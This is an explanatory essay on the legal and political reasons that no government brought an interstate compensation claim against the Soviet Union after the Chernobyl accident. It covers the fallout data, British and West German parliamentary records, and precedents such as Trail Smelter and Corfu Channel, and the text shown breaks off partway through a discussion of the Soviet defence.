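# Why no state sought compensation from the Soviet Union after Chernobyl

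## The accident and what a claim between states requires

The Chernobyl disaster was an accident at a Soviet nuclear power plant in northern Ukraine on 26 April 1986. It caused the largest uncontrolled radioactive release on record from any civilian operation, and the fallout contaminated farmland, forests and lakes across much of Europe. Governments outside the Soviet Union restricted food and compensated their own farmers. None of them brought an interstate claim, a formal demand made through diplomacy or before an international court or tribunal that another state make good a loss. Nor did any state bring one against Japan after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The explanation lies partly in what happened in April and May 1986 and partly in what a state needs before it can claim.

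### The explosion at reactor 4

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl was an RBMK-1000, a Soviet design in which water boils in pressure tubes surrounded by graphite. It was due to shut down for its yearly overhaul, and the staff planned to use the shutdown to test whether a turbine could still supply emergency power to parts of the plant as it ran down after its steam was cut off. The West German government's report to its parliament, Bundesregierung (1986), records that the station had run such tests before. This time the operators broke the operating rules by keeping the reactor running during the test so that they could repeat it immediately.

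The test programme called for 700 to 1,000 megawatts of thermal power. During the night output fell below 30 megawatts, and by 1:00 am it was about 200, a level at which the rules forbade running the reactor. The operators began the test anyway. At 1:23 am, shortly after they shut off the steam, the power surged. *Environmental Consequences of the Chernobyl Accident and their Remediation* (2006), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and other UN bodies, explains that the surge turned the cooling water to steam, the loss of water increased the power further, and a steam explosion destroyed the reactor. The graphite then caught fire, and radioactive material continued to escape until 6 May.

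Soviet accounts of the cause differed according to the audience. The report that the Soviet delegation gave to foreign experts in Vienna in August 1986 mainly blamed the staff for bringing the reactor into a forbidden state. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), which draws on the Politburo's own record, shows that Boris Shcherbina, the head of the investigating commission, had already told the Politburo on 3 July that reactors of this type were "potentially dangerous" by design. His commission held a ministry and two state institutes responsible alongside the operators. The UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, attributes the accident to both improper operation and flaws in the reactor's design in *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2011).

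Two workers died in the immediate aftermath. Another 134 plant staff and emergency workers developed acute radiation syndrome, which killed 28 of them. The Soviet authorities evacuated 115,000 people in 1986 and later resettled a further 220,000.

### How the fallout spread, and how Sweden found it

Iodine-131 and caesium-137 account for most of the radiation dose to the public. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every 8 days and was dangerous for some weeks, mainly through milk. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years and remains in soil, forests and the animals that graze there. Particles of nuclear fuel were heavy and fell within a few tens of kilometres of the plant, but gases and very fine particles travelled thousands of kilometres.

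The wind blew in every direction over the first five days, so different countries received material from different stages of the fire. According to a reconstruction reproduced by the IAEA, material released before noon GMT on 26 April travelled over Belarus and Lithuania towards Sweden and Finland. Over the next 24 hours the plume moved towards Poland and then turned south-west. Later releases moved east into Russia, then towards Romania, and in the first days of May across the Black Sea to Turkey. Contaminated air reached West Germany on 29 April, and concentrations there peaked between 30 April and 3 May. It crossed Britain in early May. Almost all the caesium that fell on Britain that year was in a soluble or exchangeable form, which moves easily through soil and water and can readily enter living things.

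The outside world learned of the accident from a Swedish power station, as the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) recounts. At about 10 am on Monday 28 April, the Forsmark plant, on the Baltic coast, reported raised radiation. Employees had set off monitors at the gate as they left, after walking across open ground. The managers suspected their own reactors and sent home everyone they could spare, though they found nothing abnormal inside the buildings or in the stacks. Then Studsvik, a research centre some 200 kilometres down the coast, also reported abnormal levels, and colleagues in Finland and Denmark confirmed that they were seeing the same thing.

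Sweden's defence research institute traced the radiation to the Soviet Union using sensitive air filters that it ran to check compliance with nuclear test bans. When its analysts heard about Forsmark at 12:15, they examined the latest Stockholm filter, and the proportions of different radioactive substances on it pointed to a reactor accident rather than a bomb. Wind calculations from that morning showed that the air had passed over Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about 1 pm the analysts had ruled out every Swedish reactor and listed five possible sites in the Soviet Union, including Chernobyl. Air force jets collected samples over the Baltic that afternoon, partly to rule out the remote possibility that a reactor-powered satellite had fallen out of orbit. Some of Sweden's permanent measuring stations had begun to register the cloud on 27 April, but the institute did not start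 gathering their data systematically until the 28th.

Moscow announced nothing until that evening, more than two and a half days after the explosion, when Soviet television news broadcast a few sentences from the Council of Ministers. *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident* (Christensen 1986), a UPI news agency dispatch, quotes the statement as saying that an accident had damaged a reactor, a government commission was at work, and "measures have been undertaken to eliminate the consequences of the accident". The statement gave no date for the accident, no figures and no advice for neighbouring countries. Sweden, Finland, Norway and Denmark had already reported raised radiation. The White House said that the United States had apparently received no notice through diplomatic channels, and Savranskaya notes that the CIA learned of the accident from Sweden before the Soviet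 announcement. A full technical account came only at the Vienna meeting in late August. The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours sooner, but whether international law required it to do so is a separate question.

### An uneven deposit

Rain decided where the caesium came down. Where the cloud passed over in dry weather it left comparatively little, and where it met a shower it could leave a heavy deposit hundreds of kilometres from the reactor. Scientists measure the deposit in becquerels (one radioactive decay per second) per square metre, and they commonly draw the line for "contaminated" land at 37,000 becquerels, or 37 kBq. That is about ten times what the atmospheric bomb tests had left in Europe. The IAEA gives these areas for 1986:

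| Country | 37–185 kBq/m² of caesium-137 (km²) | Above 185 kBq/m² (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 49,800 | 8,100 |
| Ukraine | 37,200 | 4,700 |
| Belarus | 29,900 | 16,600 |
| Sweden | 12,000 | none |
| Finland | 11,500 | none |
| Austria | 8,600 | none |
| Norway | 5,200 | none |
| Bulgaria | 4,800 | none |
| Switzerland | 1,300 | none |
| Greece | 1,200 | none |
| Italy | 300 | none |
| Slovenia | 300 | none |

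Outside the Soviet Union this comes to about 45,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Denmark. The ranking does not closely follow distance from Ukraine, since it includes Sweden and Norway but not Poland, which borders Ukraine.

The national totals do not show the differences within each country, which were just as large. Around the Swedish towns of Gävle and Sundsvall the deposit exceeded 85 kBq per square metre and in places reached 200, slightly above the table's maximum. The far north of Sweden received hardly any. Outdoor radiation near Gävle rose about a hundredfold at first, while some of the country's permanent stations detected no increase. In West Germany, according to the federal government, radioactivity on the ground and on plants rose to twice the natural level in the north and up to ten times that level in the south.

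The 37 kBq line is also an imperfect guide to who suffered a loss. Neither Britain nor West Germany appears in the table, although the same IAEA report lists Germany among the countries with major contaminated areas. Many European governments changed farming practices or withdrew food from sale, especially fresh milk. A dairy farmer could lose his income because of iodine that had decayed by the summer and would not show on a map of caesium.

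### State responsibility and civil liability

Someone who suffers a loss from a foreign reactor might seek payment through state responsibility or civil liability. State responsibility requires a state that breaks a rule of international law to make reparation to the injured state. Civil liability requires a person or company, such as the reactor's operator, to compensate victims under national law or a treaty.

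The *Vienna Convention on civil liability for nuclear damage* (1963), in the United Nations Treaty Series, shows how civil liability works for nuclear accidents. Victims sue the operator of the plant, normally in the courts of the country where the accident happened. They must prove the damage and its cause but not fault, because the operator's liability is "absolute", with a few exceptions such as war or a grave natural disaster. They cannot sue the designer or the builder, since the convention places all liability on the operator, a rule lawyers call channelling. The country where the plant stands may cap the operator's liability, though not below 5 million US dollars per accident at the 1963 gold price, and it must pay the difference if the operator's insurance falls short of the cap. The right to compensation usually lapses after ten years. The convention counts states as "persons", so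 a government that runs a power station can be liable as an operator. It would then owe what any other operator would, even if nobody had found that it broke international law.

A claim based on state responsibility has no cap and no designated court, and the claimant must prove more than damage and cause. If the claim succeeds, the responsible state must make full reparation. The International Law Commission's *Diplomatic Protection* (2006), a set of draft articles with commentary by the UN body that codifies international law, lists the forms reparation can take: restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation, or giving satisfaction, which usually means an acknowledgement or an apology.

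A government can claim for its own losses, such as the money Sweden spent on survey flights, a round-the-clock emergency centre and food testing. It can also claim for its citizens' losses, such as those of a herder whose reindeer meat is banned from sale, through a procedure called diplomatic protection. The Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel wrote in 1758 that whoever ill-treats a citizen indirectly injures the state, and in 1924 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state which takes up its subject's case is asserting its own right. The International Law Commission calls this idea a fiction and an exaggeration, but keeps the procedure because individuals have few remedies of their own against a foreign state.

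A state claiming on behalf of its citizens must meet two extra conditions. The injured person must hold that state's nationality from the injury until the state presents the claim. He must also usually have tried the courts of the other state first, a requirement known as exhausting local remedies. Applied literally, this would require a Swedish herder to sue in a Soviet court. The Commission's draft makes an exception where the victim had no relevant connection with the state that injured him, and its commentary gives Chernobyl as an example. The reasoning is that a merchant who settles abroad accepts the local courts along with the other risks of living there, but a farmer harmed by fallout from another country never accepted those risks.

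However, this was not settled law in 1986. Even twenty years later the Commission conceded that neither court decisions nor state practice gave clear guidance on such an exception. Soviet lawyers could therefore have raised the objection against any claim for the losses of farmers and herders, but not against a government's claim for its own direct losses, which the local remedies rule does not cover.

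### The four requirements

In November 1986 the West German government distinguished between whether claims against the Soviet Union existed, how far they extended and how they could be enforced. A claim between states requires a rule that the other state broke, a forum or a willing counterpart, and proof and valuation of the damage. It also requires a government that thinks the claim is worth making.

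To hold the Soviet Union responsible, a claimant had to identify a rule that bound it in April 1986 and show that its conduct broke that rule. Proof of damage alone was not enough. Few treaties contained a suitable rule. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) says there had been "little by way of legally binding international commitments" on nuclear safety, in contrast to shipping and aviation. A power station stays inside one country, and governments had treated its safety as that country's business. A claimant would therefore have turned to customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, and above all to the no-harm rule, under which a state must not let activities on its territory cause significant harm in another state.

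A government can protest, request an inquiry or propose negotiations on its own, but to obtain compensation it needs either the other state to be willing to settle or a court that can hear the case. An international court can hear a case only against a state that has consented to its jurisdiction. A state may give that consent long before the dispute, in a treaty or a general declaration, or afterwards, in an agreement to send that dispute to arbitration.

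**Proof and valuation.** The claimant must show that the reactor caused the loss and put a figure on it. Swedish analysts had traced the cloud to a handful of Soviet sites within three hours of the report from Forsmark, and Moscow confirmed the source the same evening. Linking a particular loss to the fallout would have been harder, especially because the deposit varied so much over short distances and many of farmers' losses came from their own authorities' decisions about which food was fit to sell.

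A claim between states requires a government that thinks it worth making. International law gives a state the right to take up its citizens' losses but does not oblige it to. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, a dispute between Belgium and Spain over a bankrupt power company, the International Court of Justice held that the state is the "sole judge" of whether to grant its protection, how far and for how long. It may decide on political grounds unrelated to the case. The International Law Commission tried to soften this in 2006 by recommending that states give "due consideration" to acting when the injury is significant, but victims cannot enforce a recommendation. A farmer whose government declines to act has no remedy in international law and can only try his own country's courts. The government need not choose at once. It can issue a reservation of rights, a formal notice that it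 may claim later, which takes little effort and is not itself a claim.

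## What governments said about claiming, 1986 to 1996

Britain formally reserved its right to claim compensation on 10 July 1986, about eleven weeks after the accident, but never made a claim. Ministers answered questions about it in Parliament for the next ten years. The West German government explained within seven months why it was looking elsewhere for compensation.

### Britain

The British government decided to reserve its rights before deciding whether to claim compensation. On 1 July 1986 John Home Robertson, a Labour member of parliament, asked whether the government would seek compensation from Moscow for losses to British agriculture. According to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament, the Foreign Office minister Lynda Chalker replied that the government was studying a possible claim, on its own behalf or for its nationals, and intended "in any case" to reserve all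 its rights. Such a reservation protects a state if others later argue that it gave up its claim by staying silent.

Ministers also raised the matter in person when Vsevolod Murakhovsky, who chaired the Soviet state committee for agriculture and the food industry, visited Britain that July. According to Hansard (1986), the agriculture minister, Michael Jopling, told him about the concerns of the government and of farmers, and the Foreign Secretary told him that Britain would wish to reserve its rights to claim compensation. By Jopling's account, neither minister asked for money.

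On 21 July Dafydd Elis Thomas, a Welsh nationalist member, asked what negotiations over compensation for farmers had been held or were planned. The Foreign Office minister Tim Renton mentioned none in his answer, recorded in Hansard (1986), but confirmed the reservation of 10 July, which covered losses to the government and to its citizens. He said Britain would present a formal claim, "should we decide to make one", only after it had assessed the nature and full extent of any damage. He set no date for completing the assessment, which could take decades because caesium-137 decays so slowly.

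Thomas asked again in October 1989, this time about compensation to offset Britain's payments to its farmers. Hansard (1989) records a one-sentence reply that the position remained as stated on 21 July 1986. Officially, then, a claim was still possible more than three years after the accident.

In 1991 another member, Paul Flynn, asked the Prime Minister what compensation Britain had received for losses to farmers and tourist businesses in Scotland, Cumbria, Northern Ireland and north Wales. The reply in Hansard was that Britain had received none, and that the Soviet Union was not a party to the international conventions on liability for nuclear damage. The answers of 1986 and 1989 had not mentioned that obstacle.

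Britain gave the fullest explanation in January 1996, after Jopling, by then a backbencher, asked what approaches it had made to the governments of the former Soviet Union under the principle that the polluter pays. In a reply printed in Hansard, the Foreign Office minister Sir Nicholas Bonsor recalled the reservation of 1986 and said the government had concluded that it was "unrealistic to expect the Soviet Union to honour such claims". He added that Britain could not have based a claim on the liability conventions, because the Soviet Union had not joined them. The Soviet Union had also ceased to exist. Britain was now helping to negotiate a stronger worldwide system of nuclear liability, which Bonsor expected the leading industrial countries and Russia to discuss at a summit in Moscow that April.

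Bonsor did not say when the government reached its conclusion. It may have done so after October 1989, or ministers may have given up on a claim earlier and kept repeating the old formula. The formula suited either case because it committed them to nothing and let them avoid announcing that they had dropped the matter.

Bonsor's point about the conventions is also narrower than it seems, because those treaties deal with civil liability. The reservation of 1986 concerned an interstate claim, which could have rested on customary law whether or not the Soviet Union had signed any treaty. In their answers, ministers neither asserted nor denied that the Soviet Union had broken a customary rule. Of Bonsor's reasons, only the practical one, that Moscow would not have paid, bears directly on an interstate claim before 1991.

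### West Germany

The West German parliament debated the accident on 14 May 1986, following a statement by Chancellor Helmut Kohl. The written answers listed in the Bundestag's record of the sitting, *Plenarprotokoll 10/215* (1986), covered topics such as caesium limits for food, additional cancer deaths, and whether a German reactor could fail in the same way. The resolution parliament adopted that day ended by asking the government for reports on the radiation dose to the population, the causes of the accident, the safety of German reactors, and the division of emergency powers between the federal government and the states.

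The West German government delivered its report on 12 November and dealt with claims against the Soviet Union in two sentences. It said that international bodies, with active West German participation, were still examining such claims. The government was concentrating, however, on improving the international system of liability for reactor accidents and bringing in the countries that had so far stayed outside the conventions, because the Soviet Union refused to recognise claims of this kind and neither side could take a dispute to international arbitration alone.

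West Germany could have sued after the Soviet refusal if it had been able to bring a case to a tribunal on its own, and it would not have needed a tribunal if the Soviet government had been willing to settle. The report treated the existence of any claim as still under examination, so it did not say that West Germany had a good one. It mentioned neither a formal demand nor a reservation of rights. The reference to a Soviet refusal suggests that somebody had raised the subject with Moscow, but the report did not say who or how.

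In public the West Germans used stronger language. At a special session of the IAEA's General Conference in Vienna from 24 to 26 September 1986, which 94 states attended, they declared that the polluter-pays principle must govern compensation and called for a worldwide liability system. Several other states supported them. The conference could not settle the proposals on liability and passed them to the IAEA's governing board. The West German statement was not an interstate claim, though a listener could easily have taken "polluter pays" as a demand on the Soviet delegation. It named no debtor and no sum, and the West German government reported it as one of four aims for future cooperation, alongside stricter safety standards, binding safety recommendations and regular international inspections.

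### Austria and other affected countries

Doubts about enforcement arose early in Austria too. The Nationalrat's *Stenographisches Protokoll* (1986) records a debate in the lower house of parliament on 15 May, less than three weeks after the accident. The opposition speaker Marga Hubinek said that Chancellor Fred Sinowatz had dwelt at length on "international instruments" in his statement. She agreed that these were needed but wondered whether he could enforce them in the Eastern bloc and against a superpower. She thought it more important not to neglect Austria's own preparations, and complained that the authorities had given the public contradictory advice.

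Hubinek was speaking for the opposition about international rules in general, so her remark does not explain any decision by the Austrian government. It does show that a politician in a badly contaminated country had identified the difficulty that Britain and West Germany later cited. She was also thinking about a future accident, because a group of reactors that she believed were the same type as Chernobyl's stood across the border, about 100 kilometres from Vienna.

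Sweden, Norway and Poland presented no claim either. Their reasons cannot be inferred from this alone, and may have differed from Britain's and from one another's. Sweden was neutral and had the largest contaminated area outside the Soviet Union, Norway belonged to NATO, and Poland was a Soviet ally.

In October 1986 the West German newspaper taz reported that a six-year-old girl was suing the Soviet Union over the accident. According to the subheading of the article, *Sechsjährige klagt gegen Sowjetunion* (1986), a victim could seek damages in the Soviet courts, and state immunity, the rule that shields a state from being sued, did not prevent this. Her suit was not an interstate claim, because no government had taken it up. But if Soviet courts were in fact open to foreign victims, Moscow would have had a better basis for insisting that victims sue there before their governments claimed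 on their behalf.

### The Soviet response

The German federal government recorded that the Soviet Union refused to recognise claims for compensation, but did not record its argument. A government refusing such a claim can deny that anything harmful crossed the border, say that the foreign authorities caused the losses themselves by overreacting, or accept the damage but deny any legal duty to pay for it.

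The West German report would have given some support to the second of these arguments. It described the restrictions of May 1986 as precautions, taken even though radiation was far below the threshold of acute danger. It also predicted no detectable long-term harm to health, such as a rise in cancer cases. The report was meant to reassure the German public, but Soviet lawyers could have quoted it to argue that West German caution had caused the farmers' losses.

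The Soviet leadership did accept that it should compensate its own evacuees, but this did not commit it to paying anyone abroad. In December 1986 the Communist Party's Central Committee announced that it had paid the equivalent of $1.12 billion to 116,000 people moved from the area around the plant (*Moscow Pays Chernobyl Disaster Victims $1.12 Billion*, Los Angeles Times, 1986). That is nearly $10,000 a person.

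The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency credits Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, with calling in 1986 for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy. Moscow could support such a regime without admitting liability for the accident that had prompted it. The Soviet Union was willing to negotiate with Western governments about new international rules, but not about its liability.

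### After the Soviet Union

Bonsor remarked that the Soviet Union "now no longer exists", but its end in 1991 did not automatically cancel what it might have owed. A claimant would first have had to settle who now owed any compensation. Russia took over the Soviet seat at the United Nations, and other governments generally accepted it as the continuation of the same state, so a claimant could have argued that Russia was still responsible for Soviet conduct. The power station, however, now belonged to Ukraine. Anyone seeking payment from the operator would have turned to Ukraine, which was itself among the countries with the most contaminated land.

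The British government may have had this uncertainty in mind when it referred to both Russia and Ukraine. Bonsor told Jopling that the two countries were considering joining the Vienna Convention, but that membership would not apply to past events. Even under a retrospective agreement, the convention's usual ten-year limit on compensation would have run out in April 1996, three months after he replied.

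Neither country was in a good position to pay. Norbert Pelzer, a German specialist in nuclear law, writes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's volume that the Soviet nuclear inheritance posed an "immense challenge" for the new states. They had to deal with Chernobyl-type reactors and replace most of their former legislation at the same time.

The break-up also created possible claimants. Belarus, which had a larger area of heavily contaminated land than Russia and Ukraine combined, became a separate country from the state that had built and run the reactor. But a claim by Belarus or Ukraine against Russia would ordinarily have failed the nationality condition, because their inhabitants were Soviet citizens in April 1986 and had been injured by their own government. Britain did not face this objection. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania regarded the Soviet annexation of 1940 as unlawful, so they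 could argue that their people had never validly become Soviet citizens.

### The reasons officials gave and the reasons scholars give

The British and West German governments both cited Soviet unwillingness to pay. West Germany also cited the lack of a tribunal, while Britain cited the lack of an applicable treaty and, later, the dissolution of the Soviet Union. All of these are obstacles to collecting money. Neither government said publicly that its losses were too small to pursue or that the Soviet Union had done nothing unlawful.

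Legal scholars have put more weight on gaps in the law. Pelzer stresses that victims could use neither of the two nuclear liability conventions then in force, and that the Soviet Union had no nuclear liability law of its own. If the girl in the taz report did take her case to a Soviet court, she would have had to rely on general law. Julia Schwartz, the agency's head of legal affairs, writes that, as a result, people outside the Soviet Union had to depend on ordinary civil or common law, where it applied, or on "the political will of their own governments".

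Schwartz gives a reason that neither government offered. She argues that the consequences of the accident were so large that no legal entity a court might have held liable could have paid compensation for them. She cites estimates that the costs had reached hundreds of billions of dollars over two decades. But most of the damage was inside the Soviet Union, so her argument explains the position of victims there better than that of a foreign government with limited farm losses, such as Britain, which could have claimed for its sheep alone.

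Another explanation is that the law was unsettled. When journalists asked experts about this in the first days of May 1986, most of the answers in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* were discouraging. Phillip Trimble of the University of California, Los Angeles, said that many international lawyers would like countries to be responsible for pollution that crosses borders, but "that principle is not established as a matter of law". The experts thought Moscow might still agree to compensation to improve its image.

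Edith Brown Weiss of Georgetown University disagreed on one point, arguing that general principles of international law already required a state to give others "timely and adequate notice" of such an accident, with enough information for them to assess the risk and protect themselves. On her view, a state could have based a claim on the Soviet silence between 26 and 28 April, even if the law on the pollution itself was uncertain.

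## Whether the Soviet Union had broken international law

A government claiming compensation in 1986 would have had to rely on the no-harm rule and a few precedents. Its best argument was that the Soviet state had built a dangerous reactor, that state employees had broken their instructions in running it, and that the authorities had told nobody abroad for more than two days while the fallout spread. The best Soviet reply was that no accepted rule made a state liable for an accident of this kind. Both sides would have argued over the Trail Smelter arbitration, the Corfu Channel judgment about a minefield, and the 1972 Stockholm Declaration on the environment.

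### Trail Smelter

John Lawrence Hargrove, the executive director of the American Society of International Law, told the Los Angeles Times in May 1986 that Trail Smelter was the "classic" case of cross-border pollution, and that "there are not many". The case concerned a zinc and lead smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the United States border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State.

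UNRIAA's *Trail smelter case* (1952), part of the United Nations' collection of arbitral awards, contains the agreement that created the tribunal and its two decisions. In April 1935 Canada agreed to pay the United States $350,000 for all damage before 1932. The two governments left later damage to three arbitrators, who would also decide whether the smelter had to change how it operated. The arbitrators were to apply American law on similar questions as well as international law.

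In 1938 the arbitrators awarded the United States a further $78,000 for damage to land and timber between January 1932 and October 1937. They rejected its other claims. The United States had not proved that the fumes harmed livestock, and the losses of local businesses whose customers had become poorer were "too indirect, remote, and uncertain". The American government also could not recover what it had spent investigating the pollution, mainly because the arbitrators thought that the 1935 agreement did not cover such costs. This decision would have given little encouragement to a government hoping to recover the cost of its radiation surveys in 1986.

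Lawyers quote the tribunal's second decision, of March 1941, which held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The rule applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and there was "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The arbitrators knew of no international decision on air or water pollution, so they took guidance from disputes between American states. They found the evidence test in a case about sewage in New York Bay, in which the US Supreme Court had said that a state suing another state bears a much heavier burden of proof than a private claimant. New York lost that case because the experts disagreed about what the sewage would do.

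The Trail Smelter arbitration gave some support to a claim over Chernobyl because it established that a state can be responsible for pollution that starts on its territory, even if a private company causes it. But Canada had accepted responsibility for the damage before the arbitrators met, and it did not dispute the general principle. The arbitrators therefore never had to decide whether a state that had taken reasonable care would still have to pay. The case also did not involve a sudden accident, since the smelter had been giving off fumes for years with the knowledge of the Canadian and US governments.

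Later accounts sometimes overstate the strength of the precedent. Van Dyke (2006), in *Liability and Compensation for Harm Caused by Nuclear Activities*, writes that the arbitration held Canada liable for more than $350,000. But Canada had agreed to pay that sum in the treaty, and the tribunal itself awarded less than a quarter as much.

### Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers, the *Saumarez* and the *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters in the strait between Corfu and the mainland. Forty-four men died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice and accused it of laying the mines or helping Yugoslavia lay them. The court's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) found neither accusation proved, but held Albania responsible because it had known about the minefield and had not warned the ships.

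The Court refused to presume this knowledge from Albania's control of the waters. But it accepted that a state's exclusive control of its territory often prevents the victim from obtaining direct evidence, and it allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". Albania had kept a close watch on the strait. The nearest mine lay only 500 metres from the shore, and laying the mines would have taken at least two hours. In a test on a moonless night, experts sent by the Court could see and hear a motor ship passing an Albanian lookout post without lights. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

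An Albanian lookout had reported the British ships at about 1 pm, nearly two hours before the first explosion, but nobody had tried to warn them. The Court based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity", the freedom of navigation, and every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" to violate the rights of others. It held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5, according to the summary in the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). It later set the compensation at £843,947, but Britain and Albania did not settle the debt until 1992.

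Edith Brown Weiss relied on the Corfu Channel judgment when she argued in May 1986 that the Soviet Union should have given timely notice. The Court had found two hours long enough for Albania to warn ships, so two and a half days was surely long enough for the Soviet Union to notify Sweden. The Court had also accepted circumstantial evidence where the other state controlled the proof, which would have helped a claimant because the Soviet Union held the records of the accident.

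However, the parties in Corfu Channel had not disputed the duty to warn. Albania's counsel conceded that the country would have been responsible if it had known about the mines in time. The failure to warn was also much easier to connect to the loss, since a warning would have kept the destroyers out of the minefield, whereas no Soviet warning could have stopped the fallout from reaching Sweden.

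### Principle 21

A claimant could rely on Principle 21 of the declaration that the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment adopted in Stockholm in June 1972, rather than argue by analogy from fumes or mines. The principle recognises states' right to use their own resources, but makes them responsible for ensuring that nothing "within their jurisdiction or control" harms the environment elsewhere. This plainly covers a reactor. The international lawyer Philippe Sands, whom Van Dyke quotes, calls Principle 21 "the cornerstone of international environmental law".

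The declaration was not a treaty, though, and the Soviet Union and most of its allies had boycotted the conference because it excluded East Germany. A claimant could have argued that the Soviet Union had since ratified the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, whose preamble endorses Principle 21. But the convention's negotiators had added a footnote stating that it contained no rule on state liability for damage.

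Principle 22 of the Stockholm declaration caused a further difficulty, because in it states promised to cooperate in developing the law on liability and compensation. Kiss notes in *State responsibility and liability for nuclear damage* that twenty years later, the Rio declaration of 1992 still called on them to do so "in an expeditious and more determined manner". A Soviet lawyer could have argued that states would not need to develop rules that already existed. But the duty to make reparation follows from any breach, so a claimant who could prove a breach of the no-harm rule did not need a separate rule on compensation. Without that proof, Principle 21 gave it no clear right to be paid.

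### Lack of care or harm alone

The most important dispute was about what counts as a breach. On one view, the no-harm rule requires due diligence, and a state that has taken reasonable care is not responsible even if an accident causes great damage abroad. On the other, a state that allows an especially dangerous activity is strictly liable, so the victim has to prove only the damage and its cause. The difference mattered a great deal in 1986 because Swedish analysts had identified a Soviet source for the fallout within hours, but the evidence of whether the Soviet Union had taken reasonable care was in the files of Soviet ministries and design institutes.

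In a textbook that Van Dyke cites, Patricia Birnie and Alan Boyle describe due diligence as "the conduct to be expected of a good government". A state must have laws and controls that can effectively protect other states, and must apply them to public as well as private operators. Critics find the standard elusive because it depends on the circumstances. Van Dyke argues that it is most demanding when the government itself runs or regulates the dangerous activity.

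The first argument for strict liability is the scale of the danger. *The Chernobyl Accident*, a 1987 article by the American law professor Malone, traces this argument to C. Wilfred Jenks, who in 1966 pointed to a growing number of treaties that imposed liability without fault, including those on nuclear damage. Malone adds that strict liability removes the need for a standard of reasonable care that countries everywhere accept, which is hard to find. It also gives governments a reason to regulate dangerous industries properly, because they will pay if something goes wrong.

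Jenks himself recognised that the treaties might be exceptions, which states had needed to negotiate because the general rule required fault, rather than early signs of a general rule of liability without fault. The nuclear treaties put absolute liability on plant operators, and only the convention on damage by space objects put it on states. Malone records that the *Restatement of Foreign Relations Law*, an influential American summary, had rejected absolute liability for environmental damage in favour of measures "practicable under the circumstances". Although she wanted states to accept strict liability, she considered it the "most tenuous" of the available theories.

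She also describes an intermediate standard, under which a state is liable if pollution from its territory exceeds what its neighbours can reasonably be expected to endure. A court would look mainly at how serious the interference was and treat the polluter's carelessness as one factor among others. This standard suits smelters better than reactors, because neighbours may have to put up with some smoke, but nobody had worked out how much fallout from an accident they should tolerate.

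Malone suggests that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 offers a way around this dispute. The treaty, which bound the Soviet Union, prohibits nuclear explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state responsible. If it reflected a wider customary rule, she argues, any nuclear activity that caused fallout abroad might be unlawful. This argument would have been hard to win, because the treaty deals with nuclear explosions and a steam explosion destroyed the Chernobyl reactor. The states that signed the treaty also wanted to stop weapons tests in the atmosphere, not to regulate reactor accidents.

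### The reactor, the operators and the warning

Under strict liability, a claimant would hardly have needed to discuss Soviet conduct. The state ran the reactor, so the claimant would not have had to show that it was responsible for another party's acts. The design flaws and the operators' mistakes would have explained the accident but not changed the outcome of the claim, and the late warning would have mattered only if it had increased the losses.

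Under due diligence, a claimant would have had to prove each of these facts separately. The most visible evidence of a design flaw was that the reactor had no containment structure, the reinforced building meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Malone thought there was a "relatively strong argument" that this, together with the inadequate backup system, was negligent by almost any country's standards. The Politburo heard stronger evidence about the design in July 1986, but the record was secret, so a foreign government could not have quoted it. The record alone also would not have established what the designers and ministries knew before April, on which due diligence depends.

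The operators' conduct gave a stronger basis for a claim. They had switched off the emergency cooling system and blocked signals that might have shut the reactor down automatically. A Soviet foreign ministry spokesman said in July that the experiment had gone ahead "without the necessary precautions". Moscow presumably stressed these mistakes because they drew attention away from the design. In a claim between states, blaming the staff would have been a poor defence, since a state is responsible for what its officials do even when they disobey instructions. Soviet lawyers might have replied that the power station was a separate enterprise and its staff were not officials. But a government ministry ran it, and the state still had a duty to supervise such a dangerous plant.

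The late warning raised the question of what the Soviet authorities knew and when, as in Corfu Channel. The Ukrainian premier, Aleksandr Lyashko, told reporters that officials in Moscow had not learned the full gravity of the accident until 28 April. Malone doubted that it took two days to grasp the importance of an explosion that had blown the roof off a reactor. Even if Lyashko was right, Moscow's ignorance might not have excused the delay, because the International Court had relied on what Albania's coastal authorities knew without asking when the news reached the capital. By the afternoon of 27 April, the Soviet authorities understood enough to evacuate Pripyat, the town beside the plant.

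The failure to warn was therefore probably the easiest breach to prove, if customary law contained such a duty. It would also have brought the least compensation, because a claimant could recover only the losses that an earlier warning would have prevented. Dairy farmers who heard in time could have kept their cows indoors and fed them stored fodder, which would have reduced the iodine in the milk. But a warning would not have reduced the caesium that rain washed into pastures and forests.

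### The Soviet defence

The Soviet Union could first have pointed out that states had chosen not to make binding rules. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, the American, Dutch and Swedish governments asked the IAEA to prepare a convention on cooperation in nuclear emergencies. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, states recognised the benefits of a treaty but thought it would take time and advisory guidelines should come first. The IAEA issued guidelines in 1985 on exchanging information about radioactive releases that cross borders. Moscow ignored them in April 1986, but they were only recommendations. Sweden could hardly have argued that states already had a binding duty to share this information when it had recently supported a treaty to create one.

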